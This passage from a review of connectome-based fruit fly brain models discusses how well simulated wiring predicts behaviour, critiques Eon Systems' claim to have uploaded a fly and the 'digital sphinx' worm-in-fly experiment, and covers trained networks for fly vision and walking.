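Some of the accuracy also depends on knowledge that isn't in the connectome. Glutamate can excite or inhibit a fly neuron, depending on the receptor. The team assumed it always inhibits, in line with earlier experiments. When they assumed it excites, bitter taste and the Ir94e neurons no longer suppressed feeding, and the false alarm rate in the screen rose from 1 to 16 percent. The model was less sensitive to the synaptic weight. When the team raised or lowered it by 30 percent and adjusted the sensory input to compensate, 88 and 85 percent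 of the predictions, respectively, were correct.

Two of the failures involve physiology that the model leaves out. A neuron called Phantom makes flies extend the proboscis even though it is inhibitory, probably because it inhibits another inhibitory neuron and so releases the cells which that neuron was suppressing. Every neuron in the model is silent until something drives it, so Phantom has nothing to inhibit. The other neuron, Usnea, is important for feeding in flies but not in the model. In Usnea alone, the team suppressed a gene that neurons need to process neuropeptides, and the effect on feeding resembled that of silencing the whole cell. Usnea therefore seems to depend on neuropeptides, the chemical signals that also caused trouble for models of the worm.

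*Specific, cumulative and reversible odour learning in a whole-brain connectome model* (2026) reports a later rerun of the model on a newer version of FlyWire with 139,248 neurons. The rerun reproduced 8 of 13 benchmark results fully and 3 partly, and failed to reproduce 2. It also used reversed signs for 44 neurons in the smell system and a new minimum number of synapses for a connection, so the newer map may not have caused the failures.

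The fly model looks better than the worm model partly because its tests were easier. Randi and colleagues compared the strength of responses in thousands of pairs of worm neurons. Shiu and colleagues mostly asked whether a neuron a few steps from a sense organ would fire at all, and they warn that the model's absolute firing rates are unlikely to be accurate.

### A map that includes the nerve cord

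FlyWire covers the brain but not the ventral nerve cord, the fly's counterpart of the spinal cord, which contains the motor neurons for the legs, so a model built on it can move a proboscis but can't walk. Other groups had mapped nerve cords from different flies, but had matched only a minority of the neurons that run between brain and cord. *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* presents the Brain And Nerve Cord connectome (BANC), a single map of one female fly's brain and cord. About 1,300 descending neurons carry signals from brain to cord, and about 1,800 ascending neurons carry signals back.

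Rachel Wilson, a Harvard neurobiologist who worked on the map, describes the earlier connectomes as "kind of a brain in a vat" in The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals*. Her team estimated each neuron's influence on the others by simulating how signals spread through the map. Motor neurons received their strongest input from sensory neurons in the same part of the body. The brain regions that handle learning and navigation had weak, widespread effects, and Wilson suggests they act as "supervisors" of these local loops. She finds it "kind of a mystery" that such weak connections have so much influence on behaviour.

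John Minnick and colleagues turned this map into a running model in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, a preprint from October 2026. Their network has 172,433 units and 35.7 million synapses. It uses the 2024 model's equations and constants, including the 0.275 mV per synapse, without retuning. About 6,400 of the units are glia or other cells that aren't neurons, but these hardly ever fire.

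### Fifteen known pathways

The team first ran the network without a body. They chose 15 pathways with a known role in behaviour, stimulated the neurons at the start of each one, and measured the activity of a target neuron or muscle group. They wrote down the criteria for success beforehand. A pathway passed cleanly if it activated its target, lost most of that effect in a rewired control, and met a criterion that stood for the animal's behaviour. Seven pathways passed.

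| Outcome | Pathway tested | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Passed | Sugar; bitter; the looming detector LPLC2, alone and with LC4; the steering neurons DNa02 and PFL3; the grooming neuron DNg12 | Met all the criteria |
| Passed with conditions | Giant fibre to the jump motor neuron | Needed an added electrical connection |
| | Steering neuron DNa01 | Needed background activity, and worked only from the left |
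| | Walking neuron DNp09 | Needed background activity, and lowered leg activity where the team expected a rise |
| | Backward-walking neuron MDN | Activated the legs, but the model can't show in which direction they would walk |
| Failed | Sugar sensed by the legs | Supplies 0.02% of the target's input |
| | Looming detector LC4 alone | Silent at the planned drive, active at twice that |
| | LC16, which makes flies retreat | No leg activity at any drive |
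| | LC10a, a visual neuron involved in courtship | Worked after rewiring too |

The sugar pathway barely passed. It supplies 7.6 percent of MN9's input through 38 relay neurons. MN9 fired 1.9 times a second when the sugar neurons fired 200 times a second, and not at all when they fired 100 times. In the 2024 model, the lower rate was enough to make MN9 fire, because its builders had set the synaptic weight to produce that result. A weight calibrated on one fly's map evidently doesn't carry over exactly to another's. Differences in how software detects synapses may be part of the reason, since BANC records only about a fifth as many outgoing synapses for some neurons as an earlier brain map.

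Adding bitter to the sugar reduced MN9's firing almost to zero, which matches the real fly. Minnick and colleagues had predicted that the model would fail this test, because most of the relay neurons on the shortest route from bitter taste to MN9 are excitatory. Water alone had no effect, although it makes thirsty flies extend the proboscis and activates MN9 in the 2024 model.

Minnick and colleagues conclude that a pathway works in the network if it supplies about 2 percent or more of its target's input. Their best evidence comes from the giant fibre, a neuron that triggers a fast take-off when an object looms. LPLC2 supplies 6.5 percent of the giant fibre's input and made it fire 45 times a second. LC4 supplies 2.2 percent and had no effect when its cells fired 40 times a second, but worked at 80 or more. Seven pathways that supply 0.03 percent or less of their target's input never worked.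 The measured wiring provided only one case between 0.03 and about 2 percent, at 0.5 percent, so the exact threshold is uncertain. They acknowledge that it also depends on the model's synaptic weight.

The 0.5 percent case is the giant fibre's link to the motor neuron for jumping. The map shows only 13 chemical synapses between them, 8 on one side and 5 on the other, far fewer than the 162 needed for one spike. Electrical synapses also join the two cells in living flies, but the connectome doesn't record them, so the team added an artificial connection on each side and tried several strengths. With the equivalent of 104 synapses the motor neuron began to respond, and with 208 it spiked every time the giant fibre did. This fits the earlier arithmetic, since 162 lies between the two. A connection of 52 would have supplied roughly 4 percent of the motor neuron's input and evidently wasn't enough,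 so 2 percent is only a rough guide.

Other pathways failed because the model has no spontaneous activity. In a walking fly, DNa02 shortens the strides of the legs on its own side, so the fly turns that way. In the model, the leg neurons are already silent, so DNa02 can't quiet them, and it made them more active instead. This counted as a pass because the researchers had chosen higher leg activity on the stimulated side as the criterion, and PFL3 passed for the same reason. In the simulated body, though, higher activity on one side turns the fly the other way. These two passes show that the wiring keeps left and right separate, but not that it steers correctly.

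When the team gave every neuron a weak random input, twice a second on average, DNa02 reduced leg activity on its own side, as expected, but the effect narrowly missed the significance threshold. The same background input made the sugar response too weak to pass its test. A living fly presumably has different levels of activity in different circuits, and the connectome doesn't include those levels.

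### Finding odours in a simulated body

For the next experiments, Minnick and colleagues placed the network in NeuroMechFly, a physics simulation of a fly's body. An interface runs in 50-millisecond steps. In each step, it converts odours and looming walls into firing rates for sensory neurons, runs the network, and reads the activity of chosen neurons. The body model has its own controller for walking rhythm, so the network's leg motor neurons only adjust stride size.

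A hand-written rule also computes the turn towards or away from an odour. It compares the odour on the left and right of the head and shortens the strides on one side. The network supplies a single number for this rule, the valence:

v = (spikes in approach neurons − spikes in avoidance neurons) / constant

These spikes come from the 104 output neurons of the mushroom body, a brain region that flies use to learn about odours. The researchers labelled each type as driving approach or avoidance according to its transmitter. Earlier experiments had found that activating output neurons that release glutamate repels flies, while activating those that release GABA or acetylcholine attracts them. If *v* is positive, the rule shortens the strides on the side where the odour is stronger, and the fly turns towards it. If *v* is negative, the fly turns away. The rule multiplies the strides on the chosen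 side by

1 − 0.8 × |e| × |v|

where *e* is the rescaled difference in odour between left and right. The wiring determines how strongly the fly approaches or avoids, but the direction of the odour reaches the legs through the rule.

Twenty simulated flies, which differed only in their random inputs and starting conditions, walked through nine arenas with 32 odour sources in all. Most arenas had walls in the way. With the measured wiring, a fly reached 30.25 sources on average (95 percent). With rewired connections it reached 5.80 (18 percent), and without the mushroom body 3.45. A random walk at the same speed reached 2.20.

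The score of 95 percent is weak evidence that the wiring can navigate, because the network contributed little more than a constant. The mushroom body's output averaged about 154 spikes per step in each of the 180 runs with intact wiring, and the valence stayed close to 1.41. In a smaller arena with three sources, the researchers removed the mushroom body and fixed the valence at 1.44, and the fly still reached all three sources in every run. A rewired fly with the same fixed valence reached 2.55 sources on average, and an intact fly with its valence fixed at zero reached none.

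Unlike the rewired network, the measured wiring carries a strong signal from the odour receptors to the approach neurons. The rewired network's valence was only 0.11, and in the one run where the team recorded every neuron, 2 percent of its mushroom body was active, compared with 77 percent in the intact network. This comparison can mislead, because the shuffle silenced most of the region that the steering rule reads.

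Removing the mushroom body barely changed the firing of the leg motor neurons, so the fly kept walking but lost its way. With the same number of neurons removed at random instead, it still found an average of 2.55 of the three sources. Both results fit Wilson's description of such regions as supervisors. But the interface uses the mushroom body's output only to scale turns, so its builders had partly determined in advance what effect removing it would have.

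To test whether the fly was using its senses, the team recorded its leg commands, turned its starting position by 30 degrees, and replayed the commands without feedback from the network. The replayed flies reached 2 percent of the sources, while flies that started at the same angle with their senses working reached 94 percent. Navigation therefore depended on feedback, as it would with almost any controller that steers by smell.

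The team found stronger evidence that the wiring itself can steer when it switched off every turning rule and let the leg motor neurons act alone. Stimulating DNa01 turned the fly toward the stimulated side, as it does in the animal, by 116 degrees on the left and 150 degrees on the right. In rewired networks, the fly turned left whichever side was stimulated. But stimulating DNa02 on either side produced no clear turn, and the DNa01 result required steady activity in the odour receptors. Without that activity, stimulating the left DNa01 turned the fly to the right.

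### Learning to avoid an odour

A living fly learns to avoid an odour that it repeatedly meets along with something unpleasant. Odour signals pass from the receptors through a region called the antennal lobe to the mushroom body's Kenyon cells, and from there to its output neurons. Only 5 to 10 percent of Kenyon cells respond to a given odour. During the unpleasant event, dopamine weakens the synapses from the active Kenyon cells onto output neurons that drive approach. The next time the fly smells the odour, the drive to approach is weaker than the drive to avoid.

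Minnick and colleagues added a version of this rule to 8,377 of the connections from Kenyon cells to output neurons. Each connection has a trace that rises whenever its Kenyon cell spikes and fades over about 200 milliseconds. While a reinforcement signal is on, the connection accumulates a loss of strength

loss = η × trace × output neuron's spikes

where η is the learning rate, and the accumulated loss comes off at the end of the episode. The rule applies only in parts of the mushroom body that flies use for learning about unpleasant events. Simulated flies went through six training episodes of six seconds each. Some received the reinforcement along with the odour, and others received it without the odour. If the learning is associative, meaning that it links the odour to the reinforcement, only the first group should avoid the odour afterwards.

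| Network | Training | Valence afterwards | Flies that reached the odour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | Odour with reinforcement | −0.33 | 0 of 20 |
| Original | Reinforcement alone | −0.29 | 0 of 20 |
| One synapse class scaled to 0.15 | Odour with reinforcement | −0.53 | 0 of 20 |
| One synapse class scaled to 0.15 | Reinforcement alone | 1.38 | 20 of 20 |

With the original network, flies avoided the odour even if it had been absent during training. About 68 percent of the Kenyon cells responded to any odour, and 67 percent kept firing after the odour was gone. Their traces were always present, so the reinforcement weakened their connections with or without an odour.

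This activity comes from a loop in the antennal lobe, where 105 excitatory local neurons drive the neurons that project to the mushroom body, and those neurons drive the local neurons in return. In living flies, much of this excitation passes through electrical synapses, and inhibition is stronger overall. The model has no electrical synapses and treats each chemical synapse of these cells as full strength, so the loop keeps itself going.

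The researchers tried multiplying the output of these 105 neurons by different factors. Under a rule they had fixed in advance, they chose the largest factor at which 3 to 15 percent of Kenyon cells responded and the responses to two odours were sufficiently different. With that factor, 0.15, the share of responding cells fell to about 6 percent and learning became associative. *Specific, cumulative and reversible odour learning in a whole-brain connectome model* altered a similar group of neurons by making 44 of them inhibitory. The two projects used different maps, but both had to correct the same part of the brain with knowledge from experiments.

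A mistaken transmitter prediction also contributed. A pair of large neurons called APL normally inhibits the Kenyon cells, but the classifier had labelled both as excitatory. Minnick and colleagues kept the error to test the connectome as it stood. When they corrected it in a separate run, the share of active Kenyon cells fell from 68 to 42 percent, still far above the range in living flies.

The avoidance also depends on how the interface reads the mushroom body. When the team replaced the balance of approach and avoidance with the total activity of all the output neurons, and let reinforcement act everywhere, 19 of 20 trained flies still reached the odour. Total activity can't be negative, so the rule never made the fly turn away. Experiments on living flies support using the balance, but the builders had to know about those experiments to choose it, because they couldn't have learned from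 the connectome alone which output neurons attract a fly and which repel it.

Trained flies in the body met only one odour, so these runs don't test whether they would avoid that odour in particular. The team tested this without the body, in the network with the scaled synapses. They trained the network on an odour that activates five types of receptor, then presented a second odour. At the lower of two training strengths, the second odour's effect on the output neurons weakened 13 percent as much as the trained odour's if the two shared none of these receptor types, and 96 percent as much if they shared four. Real flies also generalise more between odours that activate similar Kenyon cells.

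The model's initial tendency to approach odours comes from the measured wiring and the labels that the researchers gave to the output neurons. The researchers also control the punishment, switching on the reinforcement signal themselves instead of leaving it to the model's own dopamine neurons. The model has no hunger because the network leaves out internal state and neuromodulation. In the untrained network, reaching one odour source therefore cannot make the next one less attractive.

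## Eon's virtual fly and the worm brain in a fly's body

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco start-up, connected the 2024 model of the fly brain to a simulated body and announced that it had uploaded a fruit fly. About two weeks later, a group at the University of Washington released a simulated fly that walked realistically with a brain model based on a worm's wiring. This result suggests that lifelike movement in a simulated body is poor evidence about the brain model connected to it.

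### The announcement

Eon's co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross posted a video in which a virtual fly wanders over sand, stops to clean itself and eats slices of banana, beside a display of flickering neurons. In his announcement, quoted in *The First whole-brain emulation* (Clark, 2026), he called the fly "a copy of a biological brain" and denied that it was a reinforcement-learning policy imitating biology. The company's chief executive went further in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (Andregg, 2026), describing "a real uploaded animal" with "91% behavior accuracy". He took this as a sign of how much information the wiring itself captures.

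The 91 percent figure almost certainly comes from tests of the brain model that Philip Shiu, now Eon's head of engineering, and his colleagues published in 2024. The model had no body then, so the figure doesn't measure how well the virtual fly behaves.

### How the virtual fly works

Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), a technical post from 10 March, describes the project as an integration of existing parts. The team took the brain model, a separate model of the fly's visual system, and the NeuroMechFly body, and ran them in a loop:

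1. Events in the virtual world activate sensory neurons. Sugar on the legs or mouthparts activates taste neurons, and virtual dust activates touch neurons in the antennae.
2. The brain model computes its response.
3. Software reads the activity of a few chosen neurons and converts it into commands.
4. Controllers in the body model carry out the commands for 15 milliseconds, which changes what the fly senses, and the loop starts again.

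| Behaviour | Neurons that the software reads |
| --- | --- |
| Turning | DNa01 and DNa02 |
| Forward speed | oDN1 |
| Cleaning the antennae | Antennal descending neurons |
| Feeding | The proboscis motor neuron MN9 |

The software ignores nearly all of the fly's descending neurons. Eon Systems compares this to predicting a car's path from its steering wheel, accelerator and brake, without simulating combustion in the engine. The analogy is reasonable for predicting where the fly goes, but it also means that Eon needs someone else's software to move the legs. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* points out that in a living fly, about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord turn commands from the descending neurons into coordinated leg movements. Eon's model has none of these nerve cord neurons and instead uses slightly modified NeuroMechFly controllers, which learned to walk by imitating real flies.

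Vision contributes even less. Eon feeds the visual model's output into the brain model but calls it "decorative" because it doesn't substantially influence the fly's behaviour. The Carboncopies Foundation, which works on brain emulation, writes in its critique *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* that the flickering neurons in the video came from this visual model. The neural activity viewers saw therefore had little to do with the behaviour shown beside it.

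The team also had to decide how strongly sugar should drive the taste neurons, and how sharply the fly should turn when DNa02 fires at a given rate. The connectome doesn't contain these numbers, and Eon acknowledges choosing them by hand, somewhat arbitrarily. Even a perfect brain model would have this interface problem, because it needs some rule for turning its activity into movement. A poor rule can produce the wrong movements even when the model is accurate, and it can also hide a model's faults.

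Eon Systems is much more cautious in this post than Andregg was two days earlier. It warns against reading the results as "a proof that structure alone is sufficient" to recover everything a fly does, and expects that a broad range of behaviour will require more learning, more recordings and better motor interfaces. Andregg later told The Verge that uploading isn't a "binary concept" and comes in levels. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* replies that, by that standard, the 2024 brain model would have been a partial upload before Eon worked on it, as would any model that uses anatomical wiring. That seems right. The virtual fly is a partial copy, and it falls well short of the 2008 roadmap's definition of an emulation.

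The virtual fly's attraction to sugar comes from a real animal, because the connectome links sugar-sensing neurons to feeding. But the model largely lacks hunger and other internal states, so it gives little support to Andregg's hope that human uploads will be "aligned, with your values, memories, relationships, and moral intuitions".

### How much the brain model contributed

According to *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, a short script could have produced much the same video by making the fly groom if there is dust, feed if there is sugar, and otherwise walk forward. Nobody seems to have tried this with Eon's fly, but there is evidence that it would work. The developers of NeuroMechFly had already published a similar-looking video of their fly performing a task without a connectome. And in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, a simulated fly still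 found every odour source in a small arena when a constant replaced its mushroom body's output.

Even so, Eon's brain model may well have been selecting behaviours for the right reasons, since it had already correctly predicted which neurons respond to sugar and to touch on the antennae. The video adds very little to that earlier evidence.

Srinivas Turaga, who leads a group at the Janelia Research Campus, made a similar criticism in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*. He said that any random network might generate a walking fly if connected to NeuroMechFly in this way, and that nobody could tell whether Eon's was more accurate without knowing how it was built. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported that Eon had released code for the brain model but not for the link to the body, which was the new part. Shiu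 partly agreed with the critics. He told The Transmitter that the system is "not a full blown copy of a fly" and that he might prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model.

Accounts differ on how Eon joined the parts. The Transmitter reports that the company used deep reinforcement learning (reinforcement learning with a multi-layered network) to connect them and train them to walk like a fly. Eon Systems describes hand-chosen mappings and controllers trained by imitation, and mentions reinforcement learning only as another way to set the mappings. The two accounts may overlap, since a controller can learn to imitate an animal by being rewarded for matching its movements. But they conflict on whether training shaped the link between brain and body, and settling that would require the code, which has not been released.

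### A worm's wiring in a fly's body

Bingni Brunton's group at the University of Washington had started its own project in December 2025, before Eon's video appeared, and rushed out a preprint in response. In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) connected a model of the worm *C. elegans* to a different simulated fly body and trained the combination to walk. They named it after the mythical creature with a human head and a lion's body. Worms have no legs, and a fly has more motor neurons for its legs alone than the worm has neurons in total. If the worm's wiring could produce realistic fly walking, the realism couldn't be due to a faithful copy of a fly's brain.

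The fly's body has 148 sensors, which report the angles of its legs and body and how fast they are changing. Brunton and colleagues sent these readings to the worm's 82 sensory neurons through a random projection, which gives each neuron an arbitrary mixture of all the readings. If *p* is the list of normalised readings and *R* is a fixed table of 82 × 148 random numbers, the worm's input is

u = R · tanh(p)

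where tanh squashes each reading into the range from −1 to 1. A neuron that detects chemicals in a real worm might receive mostly knee angles.

The input then spreads through the 302 neurons of the worm model. Brunton and colleagues set the connection strengths from synapse counts and their signs from neurotransmitters, and trained neither. A separate artificial network, the decoder, compresses the activity of the worm's motor neurons into 16 numbers and produces torques for the 42 actuators that move the fly's legs. The legs move, the sensors measure the new angles, and the cycle repeats. Reinforcement learning adjusted the decoder until the legs followed the recorded joint movements of real walking flies.

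This works because walking is repetitive. As the legs swing back and forth, the sensor readings rise and fall in a cycle, and so does the activity of the worm's neurons, each with its own size and timing. The decoder only has to learn which combination of these signals goes with which leg movement. Suppose that one neuron's activity follows sin(ωt) and another's follows cos(ωt), where ω sets the speed of the cycle. A weighted sum of the two is

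a·sin(ωt) + b·cos(ωt) = A·sin(ωt + φ), with A = √(a² + b²) and tan φ = b/a

With the right *a* and *b*, the decoder can produce a wave of any size and timing at that frequency. Real joint movements are more complicated than a single wave, but the decoder can use many more neurons and combine their signals in nonlinear ways, regardless of which animal the neurons came from.

Engineers call this arrangement reservoir computing. They leave a network with rich internal activity unchanged and train only the part that reads that activity. Brunton and colleagues think a randomly connected network would have worked as well as the worm's. They are probably right, but they didn't test it, and a reviewer for the journal *eLife* asked them to.

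### Lifelike walking as evidence

How strongly realistic walking supports the claim that a brain model is faithful depends on a ratio:

P(realistic walking | faithful model) / P(realistic walking | unfaithful model)

The sphinx shows that the bottom number can be high when a trained decoder connects the brain to the body. If both numbers are close to 1, so is the ratio, and the walking is no evidence either way. The ratio would be larger for a behaviour that the builders hadn't trained the system to produce.

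*eLife* published the work with its reviews in August 2026. The journal's editors called it "valuable" and the evidence for its basic claim "solid", but asked for more extensive analysis and a better description of the methods. One reviewer thought the sphinx itself lacked rigour, and said the criticism of Eon also applies to much published academic work that uses reinforcement learning to fill in missing parameters.

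Two other reviewers questioned whether the sphinx is as meaningless as its makers claim. Worms crawl by rhythmic bending, and rhythm-generating circuits are thought to drive fly walking too, so the decoder might be using a real rhythm from the worm's wiring. Brunton and colleagues attribute the cyclic activity to signals from the stepping legs. That seems more likely, but testing a shuffled worm connectome would answer the reviewers better. One reviewer also suspected that the trick would be harder with behaviours that aren't rhythmic, such as navigating by sight. The sphinx is therefore strong evidence about walking, but weaker evidence about behaviour in general.

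It also differs from Eon's method. If Eon's description is correct, its software reads a few neurons according to their functions in real flies, whereas the sphinx's decoder could use the worm's motor neurons in any way that worked. Eon's choice makes more biological sense, but in both systems the leg movements come from a component trained to walk like a fly.

### Telling a copy from a trained puppet

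The obvious first test is to train the same decoder for the same time on the real connectome and on a shuffled one. If both flies walk equally well, the real wiring isn't responsible for the walking.

However, the result can depend on how the connectome is shuffled. In *Null-model treatment of the sensory-motor boundary changes an evolutionary connectome comparison*, Park (2026) let simulated foraging flies evolve for 600 generations with either a compressed fly connectome or a shuffled version of it. Flies with conventionally shuffled brains ended up foraging better than those with the real wiring. The shuffles had given them a quick way to react to odours by sending more than 10 percent of the smell neurons' output straight to the descending neurons, compared with 0.012 percent in the connectome. When Park shuffled only the connections between the sensory and motor ends, the average difference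 fell within the margin set for calling the two equal. Adding the shortcut to the real connectome improved its foraging in all ten repetitions. A connectome can therefore lose to a shuffled network, or perhaps beat one, because of a few direct routes rather than the rest of the wiring.

Researchers can also test the system in situations it wasn't trained for. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, examined popular demonstrations in which fly connectomes appeared to play video games. The maker of the demonstration that used Beat Saber, a rhythm game, said the system was overtrained on a single track and couldn't play others. Other projects trained a flexible network on top of the connectome, which in Mineault's view made the connectome "beside the point". Fixing the interface and the success criteria before the test, as Minnick and colleagues did for their pathway tests, also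 leaves less room for this kind of fitting.

But a well-trained puppet could pass many behavioural tests, so researchers also need to examine the model's internal workings. Carboncopies Foundation suggests checking whether a digital fly has the same internal compass as a living one, a ring of neurons whose activity tracks the direction the fly is facing. It also suggests checking whether the model's behaviour changes with its internal state, as a fly's does, and whether the model has the memories of an individual fly. Eon's fly would fail the internal-state test because it has almost no internal states. The memory test is too strict for a species-generic emulation, but an upload of a particular fly would have to pass it.

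One *eLife* reviewer asked how Brunton and colleagues could have recognised a meaningless model if they had used a fly's brain and sensible sensory connections. The best way is probably to silence or stimulate a neuron in the model, then do the same in a living fly and see whether the model predicted the result. Shiu and colleagues did this with their brain model before it had a body. The sphinx can't be tested this way, because a fly has no counterpart to the worm neuron that one would silence.

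## Fly wiring with trained parameters

The digital sphinx used training only for the link between a brain model and a body. Researchers can also keep an animal's wiring and train the rest of the brain model. The best-known network of this kind models the part of the fly's brain that detects motion, and it predicted how dozens of cell types respond to light without using any recordings of them. Other groups have trained networks with fly wiring to walk, add numbers and describe touches on a leg. These networks did better than versions with shuffled wiring, but such comparisons can favour the real wiring for reasons unrelated to its quality.

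### A model of the fly's motion vision

Each facet of a fly's eye has a column of neurons behind it, and every column contains much the same cell types. Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) used this regularity in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* to build a network of 45,669 neurons of 64 types, arranged in 721 columns. They combined two partial reconstructions into one pattern of connections and repeated it across the eye, so the wiring is an idealised consensus rather than a map of any individual fly.

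Each model neuron has a voltage *V*, which changes according to

τ · dV/dt = −V + V_rest + (sum of inputs)

and the input from one upstream neuron is

α × σ × N × f(V_upstream)

Here *N* is the number of synapses, σ is their sign, and *f* is zero below a threshold and rises in a straight line above it. *N* came from the connectome. The signs came mostly from data on which transmitter and receptor genes each cell type uses, with guesses for a few types. Training determined the time constant τ, the resting voltage V_rest, and the strength α of a single synapse. Neurons of one type share the same τ and V_rest, and all connections from one type to another share the same α, so ten synapses from one type to another are exactly twice as strong as five.

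These constraints leave remarkably little to train.

| Constraint added | Numbers left to train |
| --- | --- |
| None: any neuron may connect to any other | 2,196,421,955 |
| Every column has the same wiring | 3,046,355 |
| Connections reach at most five columns | 384,605 |
| Only the 604 pairs of types that connect in the fly may connect | 55,185 |
| Synapse counts fix the relative strengths | 734 |

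Assuming that all columns are alike reduces the total about 720-fold, and using the measured connections and synapse counts reduces it roughly another 520-fold. Only the second reduction would apply to a brain region without such a regular layout.

Lappalainen and colleagues trained the network to compute optic flow, the direction and speed at which each part of an image is moving. They used clips from *Sintel*, a computer-animated film that comes with a record of the exact motion in every frame. A small decoder network estimated the optic flow from the model neurons' activity at the current moment. The decoder could not compare successive images, so the simulated fly neurons had to detect the motion. The 734 trained parameters were therefore fitted using an animated film rather than measured in a fly. The researchers also had to know that this part of the brain detects motion, which a connectome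 doesn't show.

The researchers then compared the trained networks with recordings from 26 earlier studies. Some visual cells respond mainly to brightening (ON cells) and others to dimming (OFF cells), and experiments had established the preference of 32 of the model's cell types. The median prediction across the trained networks was right for all 32, and the network with the lowest task error got 30 right. The networks also correctly predicted that T4 cells detect moving bright edges, that T5 cells detect moving dark edges, and that the cells feeding them have no preferred direction of motion. One clear error was that the best networks predicted that Tm4 cells respond to brightening, when they actually respond to dimming.

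Training contributes little to the ON and OFF predictions. When the team gave the network random physiology and trained only the decoder, it still predicted these preferences accurately. But it did poorly at predicting which cells are direction-selective and which directions they prefer, so those predictions depend on training. They also depend on detailed wiring. Networks given only which cell types connect, without the individual connections, predicted activity poorly. Networks given the individual connections, but left to learn the synapse counts, could identify the direction-selective cells but not their preferred directions.

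Lappalainen and colleagues think the method works partly because brains are sparsely connected, which leaves fewer ways to solve a task. They tested this on artificial networks that recognise handwritten digits. One network stood in for the animal, and they trained another with the same connections to do the same task. The activity of matching neurons had a median correlation of 0.85 when 10 percent of the possible connections existed, compared with 0.38 at 80 percent. Adding noisy estimates of the connection strengths raised the correlation above 0.9 at every density. This is more encouraging than Beiran and Litwin-Kumar's finding that a connectome often does not determine activity. However, signals in the digit networks travel in only one direction, which probably makes their activity easier to recover than that of a brain, where many connections form loops.

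### Fifty trained versions of one circuit

Training can produce different solutions, so Lappalainen and colleagues trained 50 networks with the same wiring on the same task. The networks fell into three groups based on how they used T4c, a cell type that responds most strongly to upward motion in living flies.

| T4c's response in the network | Average task error |
| --- | --- |
| Prefers upward motion, as in the fly | 5.297 |
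| Prefers downward motion | 5.316 |
| No preferred direction | 5.357 |

The networks in which T4c correctly prefers upward motion did best, but their error was less than half a percent below that of networks in which it prefers downward motion. The difference between these two groups comes from Mi4 and Mi9, two cell types that inhibit T4. In a living fly, Mi4 is an ON cell and Mi9 is an OFF cell, but the networks that prefer downward motion swap these roles. Because the wiring is known, recording T4c alone would be enough to reject those networks and thus determine how Mi4 and Mi9 behave.

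Networks with lower task error tended to have more realistic direction selectivity (correlation 0.60), and Lappalainen and colleagues drew most of their comparisons from the ten best. Dhawan examined all 50 in *FlyHack* (2026). T4 and T5 have four subtypes each, so 50 networks give 400 preferred directions. Only 190 of these were within 45 degrees of the direction that the same subtype prefers in a fly, compared with about 100 expected by chance. In the ten best-ranked networks, 51 of 80 were that close. A single trained network is therefore a much less reliable guide to a cell's preferred direction than the median ON and OFF results might suggest.

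Dhawan also tested which cells each network relies on. When the output of all T4 and T5 cells was silenced, 40 of the 50 networks reproduced their usual answer on at most two of eight test clips. Two networks did so on six clips, and the other eight fell in between. Some of the loss may come from outside the circuit, because the silenced cells also supply 8 of the decoder's 34 inputs.

In another experiment, Dhawan kept only a core of 21 cell types active and added others one at a time until at least six of the eight T4 and T5 subtypes had regained the tuning they had in the intact network. In 25 of the networks, this took at most 15 additions. Every successful set included the cell type Mi1, but the other cell types varied. Keeping just the motion pathway that anatomists have described was enough in only 4 networks, although that pathway did far better than random sets of the same size.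 Someone who analysed a single trained network could easily mistake its solution for the fly's.

The networks' overall behaviour doesn't show the influence of fly wiring either. For comparison, Dhawan trained convolutional networks, a standard design for processing images, on the same task. Both kinds of network were susceptible to reverse-phi, an illusion in which a pattern seems to move backwards because its light and dark parts swap at every step. Flies also turn in response to certain stationary patterns of shading, as if the patterns were moving. For each of two versions of such a pattern, only 3 of the 50 fly networks responded as a fly does, and none did so for both. No convolutional network passed this test. An emulation should have the animal's illusions as well as its abilities, but training a network to report motion accurately does not reward illusions. Dhawan considers this a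 possible explanation, though the experiments don't establish it.

### Learning to walk

The motion network uses wiring to predict what real neurons do. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested whether fly wiring is a good design for a network that has to learn a task. In *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly*, they trained a network with the wiring of a fly's whole brain to control a simulated body.

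The state of each neuron in their model, FlyGM, is a list of 32 numbers. At every step, a neuron adds up the states of its upstream partners, weighted by synapse counts with a plus or minus sign. A small trained network, the same for every neuron, converts that sum into the neuron's new state. If *H* holds all the states and *W* the signed synapse counts, then neuron *v* gets the state

new H(v) = f((W·H)(v), η(v))

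where η(v) is a short list of trained numbers that stands in for the neuron's unmeasured physiology. Training sets *f* and η but leaves *W* alone.

FlyGM first learned to imitate an ordinary network that had learned to walk and fly from recordings of real flies. Reinforcement learning then improved its performance. Its gait therefore came from real flies through two rounds of imitation, but the researchers chose its target speed and turning rate. They measured in degrees how far the fly's heading strayed from its target.

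| Network | Straight, 2 cm/s | Straight, 3 cm/s | Turning at 4 rad/s | Turning at 7 rad/s |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fly connectome | 4.96 | 5.57 | 6.36 | 8.29 |
| Rewired control | 7.84 | 7.77 | 9.72 | 13.55 |
| Fully random graph | 12.11 | 11.33 | 17.45 | 125.36 |
| Ordinary layered network | 6.76 | 7.18 | 8.85 | 13.90 |

On the hardest turns, the connectome's error was about 40 percent lower than the rewired control's. The connectome also beat the ordinary network, which has more trained parameters. It learned faster during imitation.

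Every connection in the shuffled graphs had the same strength, so these graphs lost the connectome's synapse counts and signs as well as its arrangement. This complicates the comparison, but Jin and colleagues report that the connectome still beat all the alternatives after they removed its weights, which largely resolves the problem.

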